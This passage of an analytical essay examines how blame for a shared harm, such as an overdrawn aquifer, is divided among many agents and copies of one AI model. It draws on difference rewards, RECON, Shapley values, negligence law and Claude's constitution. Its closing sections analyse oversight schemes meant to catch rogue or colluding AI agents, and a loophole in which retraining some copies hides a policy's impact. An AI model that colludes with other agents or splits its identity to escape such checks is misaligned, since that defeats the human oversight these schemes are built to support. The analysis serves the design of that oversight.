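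A designer therefore has to choose between assigning the whole harm and never penalising an agent for an act that made no difference, given what the others did. This choice affected how well sensible planning was rewarded in a second simulation, where one agent steered through a grid and another could override it, using a model of how the first would behave. Under the Shapley value, the second agent's blame was not lowest when its model was accurate, so an agent trained to minimise its blame could receive less by planning with an inaccurate model.

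### Difference rewards

Researchers who train teams of agents have long had to divide credit for good results. If every agent receives the team's whole reward, an idle agent earns as much as a useful one. A common alternative, which Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 1999, is the difference reward:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(actual actions) − *G*(actual actions with agent *i*'s replaced)

An agent's difference reward is the team's score, *G*, minus the score the team would have received if the agent's action had been replaced, usually with doing nothing, as in the inaction baselines for impact penalties. It is therefore a but-for score. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar comparison to train teams of language-model agents, partly to discourage agents from relying on others to do the work.

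Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested difference rewards with eight agents fighting a simulated fire. The simulator could replay any step without one agent's firefighting while keeping all random events the same. Teams trained with a shared reward had an average burn score of 26.6%, where lower is better. Teams trained with difference rewards averaged 20.9% and did better in all eight pairs of runs.

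An agent in this simulation earns nothing for treating a patch of ground if a teammate treats it in the same way. This is useful when fighting fires, because it encourages the agent to go where it is needed, but it is a flaw in a penalty for harm. If two agents set the same patch alight, each has a difference reward of zero and no reason to stop.

Moghaddasi also tested four learned models that estimate credit without replaying anything. They explained about 90% of the variation in the team's overall result, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. An agent could make the same kind of mistake when estimating its own impact, and accurate forecasts of the total would not reveal it.

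Shapley values do not always identify who caused a team's failure. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) points out that if the team's reward is zero, its members' credits must also sum to zero, which reveals little about who went wrong. The paper instead looks for the first harmful message in the agents' conversation. Measuring a positive harm *H*, as in the aquifer case, avoids the problem of dividing zero. Looking for the first error would not help in that case, because the agents act at once and no draw is a mistake by itself.

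### Imaginary partners

Difference rewards can also be zero because too few agents have acted. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer's *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* describes rovers exploring a planet where several must observe the same site before the team earns anything. The first rover to arrive gets no reward, so it cannot learn that the site is valuable.

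D++, a method that Rahmattalabi and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds imaginary copies of the agent:

D++(*i*, *n*) = [*G*(with *n* copies of agent *i* added) − *G*(actual)] / *n*

If a site needs three rovers and only one is there, D++ adds two imaginary copies of that rover to complete the group. The rover then receives half the site's value, which encourages it to stay. The algorithm uses the ordinary difference reward if it is at least as large as the D++ reward calculated with enough copies to form a whole group. Otherwise, it adds copies one at a time until the reward rises.

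When a site needs rovers of different types, the imagined partners should also be of different types, rather than copies. Dixit and colleagues have each rover learn which types to imagine, and they report results over 40% better than with randomly chosen partners.

D++ does not solve the problem at the well. If 50 agents draw, no harm occurs, but each of them still scores *H*/10 because adding ten copies of that agent would make the well fail. If all 100 draw, the score is zero because adding copies changes nothing. D++ is therefore useful only as a warning before the threshold is reached. Above the threshold, a designer would need to imagine fewer agents, as the degree of responsibility does when it counts the 40 others who must abstain before one draw is pivotal.

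### RECON

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) divides a joint harm among robots that are harmless alone. For example, several warehouse robots may carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at the same time and block the people who work there. In the paper's method, RECON, the robots first plan their own tasks. A central program that has access to the penalty for each joint situation then calculates the joint penalty and divides it among the robots. The robots plan again to reduce their shares while still doing their tasks.

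Each robot's share of the joint penalty *R* is

*B*ᵢ = *R* × *b*ᵢ / Σ *b*ⱼ

where

*b*ᵢ = ½ (*R*\* + *ε* + *R* − *R*ᵢ)

*R*\* is the largest joint penalty possible in any situation, and *R*ᵢ is the smallest penalty that robot *i* could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero. Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend that a robot already doing its best should receive less blame than the others.

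The formula gives every agent in the well case a nonzero share of the harm. If 100 agents draw from the well, none could have reduced the harm alone, so *R* − *R*ᵢ is zero for all of them. But each still has *b*ᵢ = ½(*R*\* + *ε*), so each receives *H*/100.

The same term assigns blame to agents that did nothing. Suppose 99 agents draw and one abstains. The abstainer could not have reduced the harm either, so it has the same *b*ᵢ as the others and also receives *H*/100. In the river with a 50 kg threshold, a third company that dumps nothing would receive a third of the blame, the same as A and B each. With a 120 kg threshold, A and B could each have saved the fish, and if *H* is the largest possible penalty, the three shares would be 40%, 40% and 20%.

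No robot can receive more than twice the blame of another, because *b*ᵢ ranges from about half of *R*\*, for a robot that can't reduce the penalty, to about *R*\*, for one that could have removed the largest possible penalty by itself. If the designer removed *R*\* from the formula, bystanders would receive almost no blame when another robot could have reduced the harm. But if no robot could have reduced it alone, the remaining *ε* would still divide the harm equally among all of them, including the bystanders.

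Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings:

- Underwater robots collect chemical samples and may damage coral if several pass close to it.
- Robots cook soup and clean a kitchen, where they must keep ingredients away from the garbage bins.
- Warehouse robots carry shelves through corridors that people also use.

In all three settings, RECON reduced the side effects more than difference rewards did, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. The penalty for each kind of side effect grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a corridor added little to the harm done by ten. This is close to redundancy, but each robot still made some difference. For 100 robots, the calculations took about 4 minutes for the underwater setting, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen.

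The researchers then ran two real robots on an indoor course, where a joint penalty applied if either or both entered certain areas. They measured how often the robots were in harmful states.

| Method | Share of harmful states |
|---|---|
| No treatment of side effects | 40.3% |
| Difference rewards | 38.9% |
| Rewards for considering others | 46.8% |
| RECON, extended version | 10.3% |

This is a large improvement, but there is only weak evidence that RECON's way of dividing blame caused it. The extended version also learned to predict penalties in situations the robots had not yet met, an advantage the researchers do not describe for the other methods. The paper's formula for difference rewards also subtracts the largest penalty a robot could have caused, not the penalty that would have occurred without that robot. Unless this is a misprint, a robot already doing as much damage as it could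 would receive no blame.

### Incentives at the well

To compare how these rules would affect behaviour, let a unit of water be worth *w* to the agent that draws it, and set the strength of the penalty, *β*, at 1. Each agent's penalty then equals the part of *H* that the rule assigns to it. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

If all 100 agents draw, they gain 100*w* and cause a harm of *H*. If only 59 draw, they gain 59*w* and cause no harm. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for everyone together if *H* is greater than 41*w*.

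Under a but-for penalty, 59 draws and 100 draws are both stable if *H* exceeds *w*, because agents who expect either outcome would bring it about. No increase in *H* removes the 100-draw outcome.

When all 100 agents draw, the Shapley value assigns each a share of *H*/100, just as shares by amount do, so the bad outcome disappears once *H* exceeds 100*w*. But equal shares also weaken the good outcome, because a sixtieth agent would now bear only *H*/60 and the other 59 would bear the rest. The outcome with 59 draws is therefore stable only if *H* exceeds 60*w*.

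| Harm | Better for everyone together | Stable under a but-for penalty | Stable under equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* to 41*w* | 100 draws | 59 or 100 draws | 100 draws |
| 41*w* to 60*w* | 59 draws | 59 or 100 draws | 100 draws |
| 60*w* to 100*w* | 59 draws | 59 or 100 draws | 59 or 100 draws |
| Over 100*w* | 59 draws | 59 or 100 draws | 59 draws |

When the harm is between 41*w* and 60*w*, equal shares do worse than the but-for penalty because the agents can never settle on the restraint that would benefit them. A designer could fix this by increasing *β*, but doing so under a but-for penalty has no effect on the bad outcome.

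If the designer used RECON's formula to divide the penalty among all 100 agents, the bad outcome would be stable however large the harm. An agent that abstained while the other 99 drew would still receive a penalty of *H*/100, so it would give up its water without reducing its penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robots do not face exactly this choice, because RECON attaches the penalties to particular states that a robot can avoid when it plans again.

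### Liability for several injurers

Economists have found the same two outcomes in the law of negligence, under which people who take proper care owe no damages. Shavell showed in 1980 that the but-for test always allows a stable outcome in which everyone takes proper care. If all the others are careful, a careless person is the only cause of any extra harm and must pay for it. Lando and Schweizer show that a second, worse outcome can also be stable under this test. Many economists had concluded from Shavell's result that courts needed no other test, even when several causes were each sufficient.

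In their example, two firms can pollute a river. If both do, 100 fish die, and if only one does, 70 die. Each fish is worth one unit of money, and each firm would have to spend 49 to avoid polluting. It is better for both to spend the money, since they would spend 98 in total and save fish worth 100.

Under the but-for test, each polluter owes only 30 when both pollute, because 70 fish would have died without its pollution. Paying 30 is cheaper than spending 49 to clean up, so both continue. If the other firm were clean, a polluter would owe 70 and would prefer to clean up. It is therefore stable for both firms to pollute and also for both to be clean. Under the Shapley value, each polluter owes the average of 70 and 30 when both pollute, which is 50. This is just more than the cost of cleaning up, so each firm will clean up whether or not the other does.

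Lando and Schweizer prove a more general result. Under a negligence rule, every stable outcome is efficient if the damages always cover the whole harm beyond what careful behaviour would have caused. The argument has three steps:

1. In a stable outcome, no party pays more in precautions and damages than it would have spent on proper care, since it could have taken that care and owed nothing.
2. Adding this up over all the parties, their precautions and damages together cost no more than proper care by everyone.
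3. The damages cover all the extra harm, so the total cost to society is no higher than if everyone had been careful. By definition, proper care makes that cost as low as possible.

The proof holds however the parties divide the damages, as long as together they pay for the whole extra harm. They could use Shapley values, shares proportional to the amount each contributed, or joint liability.

But-for damages add up to less than the total harm when each party adds less harm because the others have already done some. They can add up to more when each party makes the others' acts more harmful. Suppose the harm is the square of total emissions, and two firms that are allowed to emit 10 units each emit 15 and 25. The harm is 1,600 instead of 400. Under the but-for test the firms owe 375 and 975, which is 150 more than the extra harm of 1,200. Their Shapley values are 300 and 900. Lando and Schweizer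 find no inefficient outcome in cases of this kind, even though the firms owe too much.

They prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test partly because it can account for careless acts that cancel out. In one example, a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, but a nurse carelessly fails to give it. The patient survives in worse health because nobody treated the disease. If death counts as a loss of 10 and the worse health as a loss of 1, the Shapley values are 5 for the doctor and −4 for the nurse. Since the total loss is 1, the doctor would owe 1 and the nurse nothing. Under the NESS test, the nurse would be liable for the whole loss and the doctor for none.

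The aquifer case, where equal shares added up to *H* and still allowed the bad outcome, is consistent with the efficiency result because the aquifer penalty applied to everyone who drew. An agent could avoid paying only by giving up its water. Under a negligence rule, someone would first decide which 59 agents may draw. If all 100 drew, only the other 41 would be at fault, and each would owe *H*/41. Each of those 41 would prefer to abstain if *H* were greater than 41*w*, which is exactly when restraint is worthwhile.

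This would still work with more agents. If 1,000 agents shared the well and 59 had permission to draw, the other 941 would divide the harm, and restraint would be worthwhile once *H* exceeded 941*w*. The penalty would remove the bad outcome at the same point, with no change to *β*. But the designer would have to know the well's threshold and tell each agent in advance whether it may draw. A but-for penalty would fail even with those permissions, because if all 941 drew, the harm would still have happened without any one of them.

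## Measuring the impact of a policy or a group of copies

If all 941 of those agents abstain, instead of just one, the well survives, and the group's impact is the whole harm. So we have to decide whose conduct to imagine differently before we measure impact. Because a company can run many copies of one AI model, we could choose all of those copies, a kind of group that doesn't exist among people.

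Suppose 41 of the 100 agents in the aquifer case are copies of one model, the other 59 are unrelated to it and to one another, and all 100 draw water.

| Whose conduct changes | Draws that remain | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 99 | 0 |
| All 41 copies of the model | 59 | *H* |
| Everyone at the well | 0 | *H* |

Each copy draws once, so one act and one running copy get the same score. The scores can differ when a copy acts repeatedly. If one agent took 41 units in 41 draws and 59 others took one unit each, no single draw by that agent would have made a difference, but its 41 draws together would have.

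If the well fails, the score for everyone at the well as a group is the whole harm, no matter how many of them draw water. A designer could not use this score to decide which agents to retrain.

### Parfit's sets of acts

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, neither shooter made the victim worse off, given what the other did. But the two of them together made the victim worse off, so on Parfit's view each may have acted wrongly.

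This needs a limit, because the victim would also have lived if the two shooters and a passer-by had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group such that the harm would not have happened if every member had acted differently. This excludes the passer-by, and would also exclude the abstaining agents to which RECON assigned a share of the blame.

In the two-polluter case, when the threshold is 50 kg, the smallest group is A and B together, so the principle covers both companies, while the but-for test covers neither. At 80 kg, the smallest group is A alone. At 120 kg, there are two smallest groups, A alone and B alone, because either company could have saved the fish by itself.

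The well has far more ties, because any 41 of the 100 draws form a smallest group. These are the same groups that Halpern's modified definition counts as causes. We could still condemn every draw for belonging to at least one such group, but we could no longer use the condition to identify which group did the harm.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees with Parfit that tiny harms to many people matter, but objects to his use of sets of acts because it is hard to know exactly which acts belong to a set, and harder to settle each person's share of the responsibility. She adds that a group's responsibility does not imply that its members are responsible.

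A further, practical objection is that someone whose act does harm only in combination with others often does not know whether the others have acted, and can escape responsibility by denying that the others did. Shrader-Frechette's example is the roughly 400,000 American servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors claimed that the radiation had caused injury or death, but courts had awarded benefits to only ten. The claimants struggled to prove that all the exposures needed for the damage had occurred.

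Shrader-Frechette would rather judge each act by how much it raises the risk of harm. This works for a dose of radiation, which may slightly raise a person's risk of cancer regardless of their other doses. It is less useful at the well, where an agent that is sure the other 99 will draw water adds no risk by drawing too.

### Copies of one model

Some of these objections are much weaker when the set consists of acts by copies of one model. The copies share weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the set has a clearer boundary than "everyone who pollutes". A copy also has unusually good evidence about what the others are doing, since they are likely to respond as it does to the same situation.

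A policy here is the rule that determines what each copy does in each situation. To measure its impact, a designer can add a variable for the policy to Halpern's equations and make all the copies' draws depend on it. Setting that variable to "abstain" changes 41 draws at once. This is still a but-for test, applied to the shared policy behind the acts.

On Lewis's reading, by contrast, if a single copy had abstained, the other 40 would still have drawn. A copy might reason that the others will make the same decision it does, because they are running the same computation. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is a good reason to abstain, but a designer who can retrain all 41 copies doesn't need to resolve that disagreement.

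If only 40 of the agents run the model, changing its policy leaves 60 draws and the well fails anyway. The policy's impact is therefore zero, whereas with 41 copies it would be *H*. The table covers other ways of dividing the 100 agents among models, assuming all of them draw.

| Copies of each model | Impact of each policy | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | *H* | *H* |
| 60 and 40 | *H* and 0 | *H* |
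| 50 and 50 | *H* and *H* | 2*H* |
| 41, 41 and 18 | *H*, *H* and 0 | 2*H* |
| 40, 40 and 20 | 0, 0 and 0 | 0 |

Each model is in effect one large contributor, so the harm can be overdetermined across models just as it can across copies. In the last row, no developer could have saved the well by changing its own model, but any two of them could have done it together. A designer could divide the harm among the three policies as if they were three agents. The Shapley value would assign each policy a third of the harm, even though one model has half as many copies as each of the others.

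Measuring by policy therefore helps most when one model dominates. It also creates a loophole, because a company with 60 copies at the well could retrain 25 of them slightly and call the result a new model. Changing the 35 old copies would leave 65 draws and changing the 25 new ones would leave 75, so neither policy would have any impact.

Counting both versions as one policy closes this loophole but raises Shrader-Frechette's question again about what belongs in the set. Grouping by weights could separate models that behave alike and combine copies that behave differently because their instructions differ. It seems best to group whatever one decision could change, so the two versions belong together if the company can update both at once.

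### Charging every copy

A policy's impact of *H* should be counted once for all its copies together, not once per copy. Suppose a designer trains the model on the combined rewards of its 41 copies, and the 59 other agents will draw water regardless. If the copies all draw, they gain a total of 41*w*, where *w* is the value of a unit of water, and cause a harm of *H*. The model should learn to abstain if *H* is greater than 41*w*.

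If the designer penalizes every copy for the whole harm, the penalties total 41*H*, and the model learns to abstain whenever *H* exceeds *w*. With water worth 1 a unit and a harm of 10, the copies would give up 41 units of water to prevent damage worth 10. Penalizing the policy once, or penalizing each copy by *H*/41, avoids this.

A copy can make the same mistake in its own reasoning. If it treats its draw as deciding all 41 draws, it has to count the benefit of all 41 as well as the harm.

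A designer who treats copies as a unit may also consider only two policies, one where every copy draws and one where none does. If all 100 agents are copies, the best result is 59 draws. If each copy independently drew with probability 0.5, they would make 50 draws on average and ruin the well about 3% of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.45 cuts the risk to about 0.2%. The test cannot compare these policies when applied to one draw at a time, because it takes the other copies' draws as given.

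Numbering the copies and letting only the first 59 draw would work even better. But the copies would have to act differently according to their numbers, and the paired copies clearing balls from a table failed to act on their differences even when they had assigned roles.

### Imperfect correlation

Copies do not always choose alike, because models usually generate their output with some randomness and each copy may receive different input. Suppose a developer retrains a model to abstain, and each copy independently follows the new policy with probability 0.95, while all the other agents still draw. The policy's expected impact is then *H* multiplied by the probability that at least 41 copies abstain.

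| Copies of the model | Impact if all copies follow | Expected impact at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | *H* | 0.12*H* |
| 43 | *H* | 0.64*H* |
| 45 | *H* | 0.93*H* |
| 50 | *H* | over 0.99*H* |

With 41 copies, one lapse ruins the well, and the chance of no lapse at all is only 12%. If lapses are independent, a few spare copies make the policy much more effective. But if something in the situation makes all the copies lapse together 5% of the time, spare copies add nothing, because the expected impact is 0.95*H* for any number of copies from 41 up.

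Different models can also fail together, and the cause matters. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) compared the errors of different models on 27,842 shared test items. The median agreement between models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498. After also adjusting for item difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, so most of the agreement was consistent with some items being hard for all the models. Severely conflicting instructions, however, made joint failure about 4.3 times as likely.

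Zinner used test questions and was not comparing copies of one model, but the result is a good reason not to treat models as a single policy just because they behave alike. If two models draw too much water from a well because both misread the same confusing gauge, retraining one won't stop the other, but repairing the gauge could change both.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has published guidance that combines reasoning about counterfactual impact with reasoning about policies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants its Claude models to have. In both the January 2026 text and the lightly edited version online in late November, Anthropic writes that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though training may fall short of it.

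The January text lists factors that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm, including its probability, severity and breadth, and whether Claude would be its proximate cause. Another factor is "the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions", which is small when, for example, a user requests information that is freely available elsewhere.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". In their example, the users ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the few who mean harm would gain little from an answer, so Claude can probably give one. But Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million would misuse the help, because the possible harm is so great.

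The two ways of reasoning often complement each other. Imagining the 1,000 users determines whose requests to count, and counterfactual impact measures how much the answers add to what those users could do anyway. The expected harm of answering is then the number of malicious users, multiplied by the chance that an answer makes the difference for each of them and by the damage.

Counterfactual reasoning conflicts with thinking about policies if a copy assumes that the other copies' responses are fixed. Suppose a malicious user can get dangerous instructions only from Claude. If one copy refuses, the user opens a new conversation and another copy answers. Each copy could conclude that refusing would achieve nothing, although the harm would not happen if they all refused. The 1,000-user exercise avoids this error because it evaluates the response that every copy would give. Askell and colleagues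 suggest that thinking about policies can also help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

Suppose a rival company's model would provide the same instructions. Even if every copy of Claude refused, little would change, just as changing 40 copies does not save the well. Counterfactual reasoning then favours answering at both levels, and the rival could use the same argument.

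The constitution does not always accept that argument's conclusion. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more hesitant when someone asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, and think that giving them without hesitation would be out of character even if the user could find them elsewhere. They also want Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed. One soldier's refusal to fire on protesters may not stop the shooting, but it can if enough others also refuse. Claude should likewise refuse to help with such seizures of power. The passage does not make this refusal depend on whether someone else would do the work, which is close to Parfit's principle.

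The 1,000-user exercise deals mainly with uncertainty about who is asking, but some harms arise because many harmless answers add up. If 1,000 farmers each ask when to pump and every copy recommends the same hour, no answer does damage by itself, and none of the farmers means any harm. A copy would notice the problem only by adding up the effects of all the answers. Askell and colleagues apply this reasoning to opinions, arguing that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

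On correlation, they warn that Claude's errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations", and they give this as one reason Claude should be cautious about acting on its own initiative. The warning is about repeated mistakes and does not require a copy to treat its own choice as determining what the other copies do.

### Putting decisions under one controller

Retraining 41 copies together works because one developer controls all of them. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* extends this idea to any process in which agents decide in turn and shows when moving control from one agent to another guarantees that someone is responsible for a harm.

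Under the strict test that Jiang and Naumov use, an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. In an example with three factories and three lakes, factory 1 can use Lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. The harm occurs if the fish in any lake die. If the factories choose at the same time, none is ever responsible, because whatever one factory does, the other two can kill the fish in the lake they share by both using it.

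The paper also describes a "best-effort" test for agents that choose at the same time. Under this test, an agent is responsible if it did not take the action that would do most to avoid the harm. If three people vote secretly to kill a cat, changing any one vote would not have saved it, but each voter failed to make the best effort. At the well, abstaining never makes failure more likely and sometimes prevents it, so all 100 agents would be responsible for drawing water. The test is hard to apply to agents that act in turn, because it is unclear what the best effort would be.

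If the factories choose in order and can see the earlier choices, six of the eight possible outcomes kill fish. In two of these, factory 3 is responsible, because the first two factories used different lakes and left it one safe choice. In the other four, factory 2 has already made the harm unavoidable, but nobody is responsible, because factory 2 could not have guaranteed the fish's safety while factory 3 still had to choose.

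Giving one company control of factories 2 and 3 closes this gap. If factory 1 uses Lake A, the company can use B and C, and if factory 1 uses B, the company can use C and A. The company can therefore always save the fish, and is responsible whenever they die. Giving it factories 1 and 2 instead would not close the gap, because factory 3 could still make a choice that kills the fish.

The order of the choices matters as much as the merger, because if the company had to choose without knowing what factory 1 was doing, no pair of choices would be safe in both cases. Closing the gap also doesn't divide responsibility for the harm according to what each party contributed. When factories 1 and 3 both dump in Lake A, half of the waste that kills the fish comes from factory 1, but only the company that controls factory 3 is responsible.

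### More than one responsible agent

A designer may want several agents to be responsible for every possible harm, so that each can correct the others' mistakes. The paper calls an arrangement *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With three factories, no way of dividing control among agents achieves 2-oversight, but in a larger example one does.

Six factories share three lakes. Each lake has four factories on its shore, and the fish in a lake die only if all four dump there. If one AI agent controls every factory, it alone is responsible for any deaths. If one agent instead controls factories 1 to 3 and a second controls 4 to 6, either can send its three loads to three different lakes. The other agent can then add at most two loads to any lake, making three, so the fish survive. Since each agent can guarantee on its own that the fish survive, both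 are responsible if fish die.

The main theorem generalises this example. If some division of control gives *k*-oversight, then so does some division among only *k* agents. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the process.

The theorem assumes that:

- the process has finitely many decision points, although it may return to the same point more than once;
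- the agents act in turn, with at most one agent in control of each decision;
- an agent knows which point the process has reached;
- each outcome is either harmful or not, with no degrees of harm;
- the designer can change who makes each decision, but not the order, the options or the outcomes.

The proof assigns a number to every point in the process, with 0 for harmful outcomes and infinity for harmless ones. At each decision, no option lowers the number by more than 1, and at least one option doesn't lower it. If the process starts at *k* or higher, it can reach a harmful outcome only by stepping down through *k*, *k* − 1 and so on to 1. The designer gives one agent all the decisions numbered 1, another all those numbered 2, and so on up to *k*. Each agent could then have prevented the harm by always choosing an option that didn't lower the number.

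If the 100 draws happen one after another, this makes 60 controllers responsible for the well's failure. The number at each point is how many more draws would make the well fail, so it starts at 60. The first controller decides whether each agent may draw, until it allows one draw. It then hands the remaining decisions to a second controller, which does the same, and so on. The well can fail only after 60 controllers have each allowed a draw. All 60 are responsible because each could have saved the well by refusing all further draws.

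The result is much weaker if control stays fixed. When 100 agents all want to draw, a controller can save the well only if it controls at least 41 of them, so at most two controllers can be responsible if all 100 draw. Passing control from one party to the next makes 60 parties responsible, because each in turn can stop every agent that has not yet drawn. This arrangement may suit a company running its own agents, but 60 rival firms seem unlikely to accept it.

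The paper presents 2-oversight as a defence against one rogue agent, and (*k* + 1)-oversight as a defence against *k* rogue agents that collude. These numbers count agents rather than policies, so two copies of one model count as two agents. If the two agents that control the six factories are copies of one model, a single flaw could lead both to send their waste to the same lake. Both would be responsible for the dead fish, but neither would have been an independent check on the other.
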